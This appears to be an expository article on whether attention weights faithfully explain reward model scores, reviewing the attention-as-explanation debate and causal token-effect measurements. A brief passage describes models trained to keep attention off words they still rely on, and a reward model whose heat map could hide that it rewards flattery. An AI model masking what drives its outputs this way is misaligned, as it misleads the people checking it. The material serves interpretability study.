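# Attention Weights as Explanations of Reward Model Scores

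## How a reward model scores a response and what an attention weight is

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. Developers train it on pairs of responses ranked by people or sometimes by another language model. They then use the score as a stand-in for human preference to train a second language model, the one users will talk to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If a reward model scores an accurate, polite answer three points below a sloppy one, its output doesn't show which words caused the difference.

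To compute a score, the reward model first computes many attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each position in the text draws on each other position. The weights need no extra computation and line up with the tokens, so people colour in a response by attention and read the colours as an explanation. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also used the weights in training. They averaged the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, rescaled them to sum to one over the response, and multiplied each by the score, so that every token got a share of the score as its own reward. They justified this by saying that attention maps "can be seen as feature attribution". Whether that is true depends on how the model computes the score from the text.

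### From text to score

A reward model might score the response "It is Canberra, not Sydney." to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, and punctuation marks) and adds an end marker after the last one. The model then replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. Each embedding has 4,096 numbers in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that Nadaf (2026) analyzed in *reward-lens* using a software library of the same name.

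From here on, the model keeps one running vector per position and passes them all through a stack of layers (32 in Skywork). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their results to the running vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

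The reward models in question are decoder-only, which means that a causal mask blocks each position from drawing on later ones. The vector at "Canberra" can take in the question but never "not Sydney". Only the last position can draw on everything, and so the model computes the score there. Call it the scoring position and its final vector $h$. A linear layer, the reward head, turns that vector into the score:

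$$r = w_r \cdot h + b$$

The weight vector $w_r$ is the reward direction, and $b$ is a constant. An ordinary language model has a much larger layer here, with one output for every possible next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, replaced that layer with a projection to a single number, and the design has changed little since. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a small linear head on the last non-padding token as the most common way to build a reward model. *CRISP* (2026) uses this design on two Qwen3 models, initializes the head randomly, and sets no upper or lower limit on the score.

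Since $h$ is a sum, the score is one too. There is a wrinkle: just before the reward head the model applies a final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. Hold the scaling factor at the value it had in that particular run, fold it into $w_r$, and the score splits exactly:

$$r = w_r \cdot h_{\text{emb}} + \sum_{\ell} \left( w_r \cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w_r \cdot \text{mlp}_\ell \right) + b$$

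Here $\text{attn}_\ell$ and $\text{mlp}_\ell$ are what the two parts of layer $\ell$ added at the scoring position, and each product is that part's contribution to the score. Nadaf builds the whole library on this identity but warns that a component's contribution is a different quantity from the drop in the score after removing it, because the removal also changes the output of everything downstream.

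The formula also shows why attention is a tempting place to look for an explanation of the score. The last token is usually an end marker that is the same for every response, so its embedding cannot separate a good answer from a bad one. The MLPs process each position separately, so everything that distinguishes one response from another must reach the scoring position through attention at some layer.

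In an ordinary reward model, the reward head $w_r$ yields a usable score only at the scoring position, the final token, because the usual training ignores its output at earlier positions. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested seven reward models trained this way. Scores taken halfway through each response picked out the preferred one of a pair 48 to 60% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Scores at the final token did so 84 to 94% of the time. Half a response holds less information than a whole one, but that can't be the main reason for the largest model's low halfway accuracy, which rose from 60.1% to 88.9% after Nikulkov retrained the model to predict the final score at every position.

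### What one attention head computes

The attention part of a layer consists of many heads working side by side. Each head multiplies the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices and so makes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. For the scoring position $t$, the attention weight on position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

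with $d$ the length of the query vector. The head mixes the values in these proportions, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result $W_O \sum_i \alpha_{t,i} v_i$ to the residual stream at $t$.

The division makes the weights sum to one, so each weight depends on the others. If three positions have scaled query-key products of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth position with a product of 2 lowers the first weight to 0.40, even though the first position and its match with the query have not changed. A head with nothing useful to move must still put its weight somewhere, often on an attention sink such as the first token, which receives a lot of weight but adds little to the output.

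Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two separable jobs. Its queries and keys determine which positions it takes information from, while its values and output matrix $W_O$ determine what information it moves and how it writes that information to the residual stream. An attention weight reflects only the first job. If a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a position whose value, after multiplication by $W_O$, is orthogonal to the reward direction, that position adds nothing directly to the score through that head.

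Every head in every layer has its own attention weights, and the heads' outputs add up, so a token has no single attention weight. Drawing a heat map therefore requires choosing a layer and a way of combining its heads. Chan and colleagues chose the last layer, which they considered the most relevant to the prediction, and took a plain average over its heads. They remark that other choices deserve exploring if certain heads or layers turn out to specialise.

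That choice has a drawback, because the vectors change from layer to layer. At the input to the first layer, the vector at "Sydney" is just the embedding of "Sydney", so a weight on the position is a weight on the word. One layer later, the vector may also carry information about the "not" that came before it. Near the top, the vector at the full stop may summarize the whole sentence. Elhage and colleagues avoid calling these vectors embeddings because they believe the residual stream at a position often reserves space for information about other tokens. Although last-layer weights are the closest to the score, they are also the furthest from the words, so a last-layer weight of 0.3 on "Sydney" is a weight on whatever information has accumulated at that position.

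### Why a share of the score has no fixed meaning

Even if each token had a single, trustworthy attention weight, multiplying it by the score would still be a mistake because of how the reward model is trained.

Reward models usually learn from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in its standard form. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is

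$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimises the average of

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

over the data. Now add to every score an amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. The gap becomes

$$\big(r(x, y_w) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x, y_l) + f(x)\big) = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

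and the loss is what it was. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions that differ in this way equivalent. They yield the same preferences and, in the later reinforcement learning, the same best policy, so nothing in the pipeline picks out one of them as correct. The constant $b$ in the reward head is the plainest case. It cancels from every comparison, and the Bradley-Terry loss puts no pressure on it at all.

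Suppose "Canberra" has an attention weight of 0.10 and the response has a score of 2.0, so the token's share is 0.10 × 2.0 = +0.2. Lowering $b$ by 3 changes none of the model's preferences, and it changes none of the attention weights because $b$ is added only after the last layer. But the score falls to −1.0, and the share of "Canberra" becomes −0.1. Every other token's share changes sign too, which reverses the order of a list of tokens ranked by share.

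Some developers set a zero point for the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the mean score, because raw scores can have arbitrary scale and offset, and centred scores make reinforcement learning more stable. This is a sensible convention, but the zero still depends on which responses go into the mean, so an answer that scores above zero could fall below it if the comparison responses were stronger.

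Despite this, the method of Chan and colleagues remains valid as a training technique. They prove that adding the attention-weighted rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. But their proof does not rely on any property specific to attention and would hold for any other set of weights, so it is not evidence that the weights fall on the right tokens.

Differences between scores escape the problem. Replace "Canberra" with "Melbourne", run the model again, and subtract. Both scores contain the same $f(x)$, which drops out, and what remains is the causal effect of the token. It even has a rough unit, since the formula above converts a gap into a predicted preference. (The unit does not travel well between models. Nadaf found average gaps between preferred and rejected responses of 4.5 to 9.4 points on Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 on ArmoRM, a reward model that blends 19 separate quality scores.)

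The term $f(x)$ cancels only between scores for the same prompt. Editing a word in the prompt can change $f(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain how scores under different prompts relate. The effect of a prompt token can therefore differ between two reward models with exactly the same preferences, whereas the effect of a response token cannot, so it is safer to test edits to the response.

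### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either one without the other. They think confusing the two is dangerous, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. People can make the same mistake with a heat map of a reward model's attention. If the map highlights an insult in a low-scoring response, it looks right to anyone who thinks insults deserve low scores, whether or not the insult affected the score.

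Asking whether people find an explanation useful does little to show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the more sensible-looking heat-maps and would make better decisions, even though every highlight was false by design. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of explanations. They propose treating a heat-map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more to the model's decision than others, and checking that claim against the model. They also expect no method to be faithful in every case, and call for assessing how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

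If attention weights explain a reward model's score, ranking a response's tokens by attention should give the same order as ranking them by their causal effect on the score. Causal effect is measured by removing or replacing tokens and running the model each time. Ranks are the fair comparison because attention weights sum to one by construction, while causal effects are in points of score and need not sum to any fixed total. The causal ranking must use the size of each effect and ignore its direction, because attention weights are never negative. Even a perfect match would therefore not show whether a high-attention word raised or lowered the score.

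A match would still be indirect evidence. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on assumptions. Any ranking of single tokens assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse. It may not hold for "It is Canberra, not Sydney", where "Sydney" may have almost no effect on the score while "not" precedes it, but a large effect once "not" is removed.

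## Tests from the debate over attention as explanation

Checking an attention ranking against a causal ranking comes from a debate about models much smaller than today's reward models. Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly framed that debate in *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, the weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. Their experiments mostly contradicted both expectations, and later papers disagreed about what the results meant.

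The typical model in the debate was a text classifier with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one hidden vector per word. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted average into the probability of a class, for example that a film review is positive. With only two classes, the classifier is close to a reward model, since its final layer computes one number, which a sigmoid converts into a probability. The main difference is that everything in the classifier passes through the one attention layer, while a reward model has dozens of attention layers and a residual stream that carries information past each one.

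### Comparing the rankings

Jain and Wallace used ten datasets, among them film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and questions about short stories. For each text they deleted one word at a time and recorded how far the output probabilities moved. They then compared this leave-one-out ranking with the attention ranking by Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs of words in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

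On film reviews from IMDb, τ averaged about 0.30, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on 65% of word pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Averages on the other datasets ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each word, agreed with attention about as poorly (0.08 to 0.47).

Some of this disagreement could be noise, because most words in a long review hardly matter and their order in either ranking may be close to random. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, and also that the rankings might agree well on the top few words. But noise should have hurt every comparison, and gradients and leave-one-out still agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average. Attention also agreed much better with gradients in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention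 layer, with average correlations between 0.48 and 0.84. Each vector in that model holds information about one word, while the LSTM's vector at "waste" may hold information about the whole review.

Another objection, which Chaszczewicz (2023) reports from Neely and colleagues (2021) in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, is that agreement between two methods is a good test only if one of them is nearly ideal. Neely and colleagues found little agreement among a range of methods. The objection is fair for gradients but weaker for leave-one-out, which directly measures the effect of removing a word, although the text that remains may be unlike anything in the training data. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) strongly criticize Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, but they call this part of the work convincing.

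The test carries over to reward models if the absolute change in score replaces the change in probability. If anything, it works better there, because a score has no ceiling and so avoids the distortion that a sigmoid introduces into the ranking. Suppose a classifier's raw output is 4, which gives a probability of 0.982. Deleting a word that had added 2 lowers the probability by 0.101, while deleting a word that had subtracted 2 raises it by only 0.016. The first word looks six times as important, even though both changed the raw output by the same amount.

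Whether the result carries over is another matter. Jain and Wallace tested recurrent networks, convolutional networks and the simple word-by-word model, but no transformers.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested whether a prediction depends on where the attention goes by shuffling the attention weights among the words while keeping the hidden vectors fixed. They did this 100 times per text and took the median change in the output. In one negative review, the attention fell mainly on "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. The output also hardly changed for many other texts with one or two very large weights. Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few telltale words determine the prediction for them.

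Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights for each text, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, the search found a weighting that emphasized "was" and gave the same prediction. They measured the distance between weightings by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weightings and about 0.69 for weightings that do not overlap. For many texts, the search got close to that maximum. A heat map of the review would highlight "waste" under the original weighting and "was" under the adversarial one, and the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

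Some arithmetic shows how much of this to expect from any model with a scalar output. Take a toy reward model with one attention head, no residual path and no constant in the reward head:

$$r = \sum_i \alpha_i c_i, \qquad c_i = w_r \cdot W_O v_i$$

Here $c_i$ is the score the response would get if all the weight went to token $i$. If three tokens have $c$ = 3, 1 and −1 and attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.6. Weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0 also give 1.6, but they make the second token look the most important instead of the first.

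Attention over $n$ tokens has $n - 1$ free weights, and an adversary has to preserve only one number, which leaves $n - 2$ dimensions to move in. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the search's success was therefore unsurprising for binary classifiers, since an average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the prediction is a single scalar. A reward model gives the adversary even more freedom, because a layer with 32 heads has 32 × 178 = 5,696 free weights over the same 179 tokens. Finding adversarial weights for a reward model would therefore be very weak evidence about that model, because nearly any model with a scalar output would have them.

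Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the network. The module that computes them is trained together with the other parts, so overwriting its output gives those parts weights that the trained model might never produce. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention module might assign the adversarial weights a low likelihood. The adversarial weights therefore show that the prediction does not require the original weights, but not that they explain what the model did equally well.

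Shuffling is the more informative test because either result is possible. In the toy model, the new weights $\alpha'$ change the score by $\sum_i (\alpha'_i - \alpha_i)\, c_i$, which is small whenever the tokens have similar values of $c_i$. Some evidence suggests this happened in the LSTMs. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, report that Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) found the hidden vectors of an LSTM to be highly similar to each other. Moving weight between nearly interchangeable vectors has little effect on the output.

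In a real reward model, a null result can arise in a second way. When the last layer runs, the vector at the scoring position already contains everything the earlier layers have written there, and shuffling the last layer's attention weights doesn't change any of it. A steady score might mean that the attention weights don't matter, or only that the last layer adds little. Measuring $w_r \cdot \text{attn}_\ell$ for that layer, along with its MLP's response, would help to distinguish these explanations.

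The tolerance also needs rethinking because reward model scores have no common scale, whereas a change of 0.01 in a probability means roughly the same thing in any classifier. A tolerance of 0.05 points would be about 1% or less of Skywork's average gap between preferred and rejected responses, but could be as large as the whole gap on ArmoRM. A sensible tolerance would be a fixed fraction of each model's typical gap.

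### Removing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a narrower claim, that attention identifies the important vectors among those that enter the attention layer. They did not test whether it identifies important words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one again, and ran the rest of the classifier. The classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic or predicted the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten classes.

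Removing the vector with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But even when the highest weight was 0.4 above the random vector's, the two removals often had nearly the same effect, and in the vast majority of texts the classifier's decision stayed the same.

The toy model shows how a large weight can have a small effect. Removing token $i$ and rescaling the rest changes the score by

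$$r' - r = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i}\,(r - c_i)$$

For the three tokens above, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the changes are −1.40, +0.26 and +0.65. The second token has more attention than the third, but removing it changes the score less. This is because the change depends on how far a token's $c_i$ lies from the overall score $r$. Removing a token with $c_i = r$ would not change the score, even if the token held 90% of the attention.

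Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in order of attention, highest first, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with a random order, an order based on the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and an order based on the product of gradient and weight. Attention often did better than the random order but much worse than the gradient-based orders. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention for over half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order did better on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did.

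The results depended heavily on how much the encoder mixed information between words before the attention layer. With recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the vectors before the model's decision flipped. With convolutional encoders, which mix only neighbouring words, decisions flipped sooner. With no encoder, they flipped much sooner, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace independently found a matching result with their word-by-word model. Of the findings in this debate, this one is the most likely to hold for reward models, because their upper layers attend to vectors that have already been mixed many times. It isn't certain to hold, because the residual stream also keeps each word's own embedding in the sum, and one would have to measure how much of the word remains near the top.

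A reward model's decision can flip only between two responses, since a single response just gets a score. Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.2. One can remove attention weights in the preferred response, in some order, until its score drops below 1.2 and the preference reverses. The number of removals depends on the rejected response's score. If that score were −3, the same order would take far more removals. The counts can therefore be used to compare several orders on one pair, but not to compare different pairs. Recording the score after every removal avoids the need for a threshold.

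Rescaling causes another problem in a transformer. If an attention sink holds a weight of 0.8, removing it and rescaling multiplies every other weight by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The score may jump because the other weights grew, which makes the sink look important. Removing tokens in order of attention would often start with the sink. Serrano and Smith warn that their results may not extend to multi-head attention, scaled dot-product attention or self-attention, and a reward model has all three.

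### Retraining the model

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to overwriting the attention weights of a trained model, so they proposed tests that retrain the model. They ran these tests on LSTM classifiers with a subset of the same datasets.

In the simplest test, a baseline, they retrained the classifier with every attention weight fixed at the same value and measured how much worse it performed. On two news datasets it was hardly any worse, so they dropped both from the later tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The table gives F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on one class, where 1 is perfect) for the other four datasets, together with those of a diagnostic model described below.

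| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Diagnostic, uniform weights | Diagnostic, own weights | Diagnostic, LSTM's weights | Diagnostic, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
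| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

For a reward model, the equivalent test would be to fix the attention weights of the layer in the heat map, retrain, and count how often the model still ranks held-out pairs correctly. If accuracy doesn't drop, other parts of the model can make up for the loss of that layer's learned weights. Fixing the weights in every layer would be pointless, because the model could then only average over earlier positions and would surely get worse.

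*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) cites two studies suggesting that single layers in transformers can be dispensable in this way. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that a transformer could learn a formal language of matching brackets to high accuracy while one layer's attention pattern was nearly random. Li and colleagues (2023) found that a transformer learning the topics of texts came close to the lowest possible loss with uniform attention, because other parts of the model compensated. Both tasks differ greatly from judging a response.

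Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of the classifier from different random seeds to measure how much attention varies with the seed alone. On SST, the copies attended to mostly the same words. On the diabetes data, the copies already disagreed substantially for patients without the diagnosis, so it is less impressive that an adversary could find different weights there. Any comparison of attention between two reward models needs the same control. Its results would be harder to interpret, though, because the copies would usually start from the same pretrained language model and might agree only because they inherited its attention heads.

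The diagnostic model tests whether the attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. It processes each word without context and averages the results using weights supplied from outside. With the LSTM's weights, it did better on all four datasets than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the LSTM's attention captures some measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than faithfulness, because the LSTM could give high weight to words that are informative about the review without relying on them. One could run the same test on a reward model by using its attention weights in a small word-by-word scorer, but success wouldn't show that the reward model relied on the highly weighted words.

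Their last test was a proper adversary. Instead of searching for new weights text by text, they trained a whole second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending elsewhere. Its loss was

$$L = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where the first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, the second rewards distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The adversaries succeeded to a considerable extent. On all four datasets Wiegreffe and Pinter obtained models with F1 scores on a par with the originals, predictions that differed by 0.014 to 0.036 on average, and attention that differed by 0.41 to 0.51 on the scale that ends at 0.69. On IMDb they could push the difference in attention to 0.691, practically the maximum, and F1 was still 0.888.

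They read this as partly confirming Jain and Wallace, who were right that attention can change but exaggerated how easily. However, the diagnostic model mostly did poorly when guided by the adversarial weights, scoring 0.700 on IMDb compared with 0.863 with uniform weights. Anaemia was the exception. Ordinary training therefore seems to steer attention towards informative words, even though the predictions do not require it.

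A version of the test for reward models should require the twin to match the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, but not the scores themselves. Two reward models with identical preferences can differ in score by any amount that depends only on the prompt. Even a perfect match would not show that the original model's heat map is unfaithful, because the twin is a different model and may compute its scores from different tokens. In that case, both heat maps could be faithful, each to its own model.

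An experiment by Pruthi and colleagues (2020), which Bastings and Filippova describe, avoids this problem. They trained models to put little attention on a set of forbidden words while demonstrably still relying on those words for their predictions. The heat map therefore misrepresents which words the model relies on. Similarly, a developer who penalises attention to flattering phrases when training a reward model might get a heat map that shows little attention to those phrases, even though the model still rewards flattery.

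### Moving attention in decoder-only models

Most of the experiments so far date from around 2019 and used LSTMs. More recently, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested decoder-only transformers in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They used GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two small LLaMA models, all plain language models without a reward head. They added a bonus to the pre-softmax attention scores of function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) in every layer and head. The largest bonus raised average attention to those tokens by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA showed no significant improvement. OPT improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones, and the larger LLaMA seemed to get worse. Dangal and Shakya conclude from this that function tokens matter because of what their hidden vectors contain,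 and that the amount of attention they receive is largely a by-product.

That conclusion would fit the older results well, but the evidence for it is weak. The LLaMA results come from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while most of the null results concern longer distances. They report a change in "degradation", which could refer to the predictions or to the attention. The shift is also oddly small. The largest bonus was 2, which multiplies a token's weight relative to unboosted tokens by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so a rise of only 16 to 24% suggests that function tokens already held most of the weight or that the average includes positions without a bonus.

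Dangal and Shakya's second argument comes from a task in which models had to recall one fact among several. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT got 84.0% right and the smaller LLaMA 58.5%. They present this as the opposite of what the decline of attention with distance would predict. But they also measured a slower decline in OPT, so the model that kept more long-range attention also recalled more. Their data offer a better argument, which is that both models recalled more as the distance grew and attention fell, although the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

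The debate remains unresolved for large models. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still describes attempts to resolve it as inconclusive. According to Lopardo and colleagues, a literature review by Bibal and colleagues (2022) similarly found that whether attention counts as explanation depends heavily on the task.

### Explanation of what, and for whom

Wiegreffe and Pinter think part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Some researchers ask only that an explanation be plausible. Under that definition, a second heat map that fits the same prediction equally well is not a problem, and the right test is to ask people whether the explanation is plausible, which Jain and Wallace did not do. Other researchers want an explanation to identify which inputs were responsible for the output. Under that definition, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that a different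 explanation should go with a different prediction, and they say their own adversarial models should give pause to anyone who wants the "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. Only the second definition is useful for finding out which words were responsible for a response's score.

Bastings and Filippova start from the same distinction but conclude more bluntly that researchers should use saliency methods instead of attention. The goal of papers that use attention as an explanation is mostly to tell a model's developer which input words mattered for a prediction. Saliency methods, such as computing gradients or deleting words, were designed for this purpose. They usually take into account the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights reflect only one point in it. Bastings and Filippova also find it strange to judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients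 and then not use the gradients. Using attention saves little computation or coding, since gradients take one extra pass through the model and about one line of code.

This argument is stronger for reward models. The output is one number, so there is no need to choose which class to explain, and a saliency method can show whether a token raised or lowered the score, which attention cannot do. Lopardo and colleagues give an example from a sentiment classifier, where several methods, including attention, marked the word "questionable" as highly significant. Only two, both saliency methods, showed that it counted against the text, and attention ranked "popular" first, unlike all the other methods. They also mathematically analyse a simplified model similar to the toy reward model above, with one multi-head attention layer followed by a linear layer with a scalar output. They agree with Bastings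 and Filippova that attention weights are useful inside the model but can mislead as explanations of its predictions.

Saliency methods have weaknesses too. Bastings and Filippova admit that deleting words creates unnatural inputs, that some of the methods are unreliable, and that a list of scores per word is an explanation only in a narrow sense. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022), which tested trust in image classifiers, bears more on these methods than on attention weights. Akula and Zhu showed 180 people the predictions of a network that identifies birds, with various kinds of explanation. Their "attention-based explanations" were heat maps from five techniques, including several standard saliency methods. None of the five raised people's trust or their ability to predict the model's mistakes above the level of a group that got no explanation. The study does not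 show whether any of the maps were faithful.

The debate may have tested attention on an unfavourable case. Vashishth and colleagues (2019), whose argument Bastings and Filippova summarise, point out that an LSTM classifier barely needs attention, whereas a translation model gets much worse when its attention weights are made uniform. A reward model resembles the translation model in this respect, because attention is its only means of moving information between positions. The poor results on film reviews might therefore understate how well attention explains a reward model's scores, at least when the attention of the whole model is considered.

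Attention weights also seem to add something to gradients. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, the product of gradient and weight often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also reports that methods combining the two generally do better than attention alone. The toy model suggests why. Its gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ is $c_i$, so the product $\alpha_i c_i$ is exactly what token $i$ contributes to the score, while the weight alone omits $c_i$.

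The best reply, which Bastings and Filippova themselves accept, is that attention weights serve a different purpose from saliency scores. A saliency score may show that "not" mattered in "It is Canberra, not Sydney", but it doesn't show how the word affected the score. Attention weights can help explain this because they show which positions could draw on "not" and in which layer. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites work by Clark and colleagues, who found that some heads in the language model BERT regularly attend to a fixed offset or follow a particular grammatical relation. If a head in a reward model reliably links a negation to the word it negates, its weights are a reasonable starting point for working out how the model handles negation. One can then test the resulting hypothesis by blocking that head and running the model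 again.

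## Measuring what a token does to the score

Checking an attention heat map requires measuring each token's causal effect on the score. Researchers can delete or replace tokens, remove them one at a time or in groups, and change either the text itself or only the model's access to it. Different choices can produce different rankings of the same tokens for the same reward model, so a finding that attention disagrees with causal effects means little unless the reader knows how the effects were measured.

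The simplest procedure is leave-one-out, which Jain and Wallace used on classifiers. For a response $y$ to the prompt $x$, the effect of token $i$ is

$$e_i = r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\setminus i})$$

A token with a positive $e_i$ raised the score, and one with a negative $e_i$ lowered it. *AttriBoT* (2024), which applies leave-one-out to passages in a language model's prompt, reports that the method needs one run of the model per passage plus one for the full text. A response of 179 tokens therefore takes 180 runs. This is practical for a few hundred responses but not for every response generated during reinforcement learning.

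### Taking a token out

Deleting "Canberra" from "It is Canberra, not Sydney." leaves "It is, not Sydney." The new text lacks the answer, but it is also ungrammatical, and a reward model trained on human preferences probably gives ungrammatical sentences lower scores regardless of their content. The drop in score combines the two effects, so an article or a preposition can look important only because removing it breaks the grammar. Deletion also shifts every later token one position earlier. If the tokenizer has split a word, deleting one of the pieces creates a misspelling, so it is better to remove whole words.

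Replacing the token with something neutral keeps the input's length and the other tokens' positions. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five ways of removing the same random words from the input of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, so any difference in lost accuracy had to come from the method. The two methods that lowered accuracy least were replacing the words with the special mask token and changing the attention mask so that no position could attend to them. With RoBERTa on film review sentences, deleting the words lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than masking attention to them. With BERT, replacing their embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token.

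The fifth method averaged the predictions over words that a language model proposed for the gap, and it was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best. Hase and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a sign that the input looks unfamiliar to the classifier, but that is doubtful here because a fluent replacement can introduce new evidence. If the language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull", the review looks normal and the classifier gets it wrong.

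BERT was pretrained with a mask token, but decoder-only reward models usually have none, so researchers must choose a substitute. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried four substitutes with process reward models, which score each step in a chain of reasoning. They used each token's estimated effect to divide the step's reward among its tokens while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The table gives the trained model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

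| Neutral token | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Average embedding of the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4 |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3 |
| None (every token in a step gets the same reward) | 50.6 |

Attribution with the end-of-turn token did slightly worse than no attribution. Wu and colleagues suspect that placing this token mid-sentence adds information about whether the response is complete, which is part of what the reward model judges. The evidence is indirect because it concerns the model they trained, not the accuracy of the token effects. But the concern is stronger for a reward model that computes its score at an end marker.

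The padding token isn't entirely safe either. In the conference version of the paper, Wu and colleagues called it inert, partly because many implementations block attention to padding. But those implementations block the positions listed in the attention mask, and swapping one embedding for another doesn't change the mask. Wu and colleagues dropped this argument in the later version. They note there that in Qwen models the padding token also marks document boundaries during pretraining, and they rely instead on the fact that it almost never occurs inside a response. Also, if one inserts the padding token as text, software that finds the scoring position by looking for the first padding token will take the score from the middle of the response.

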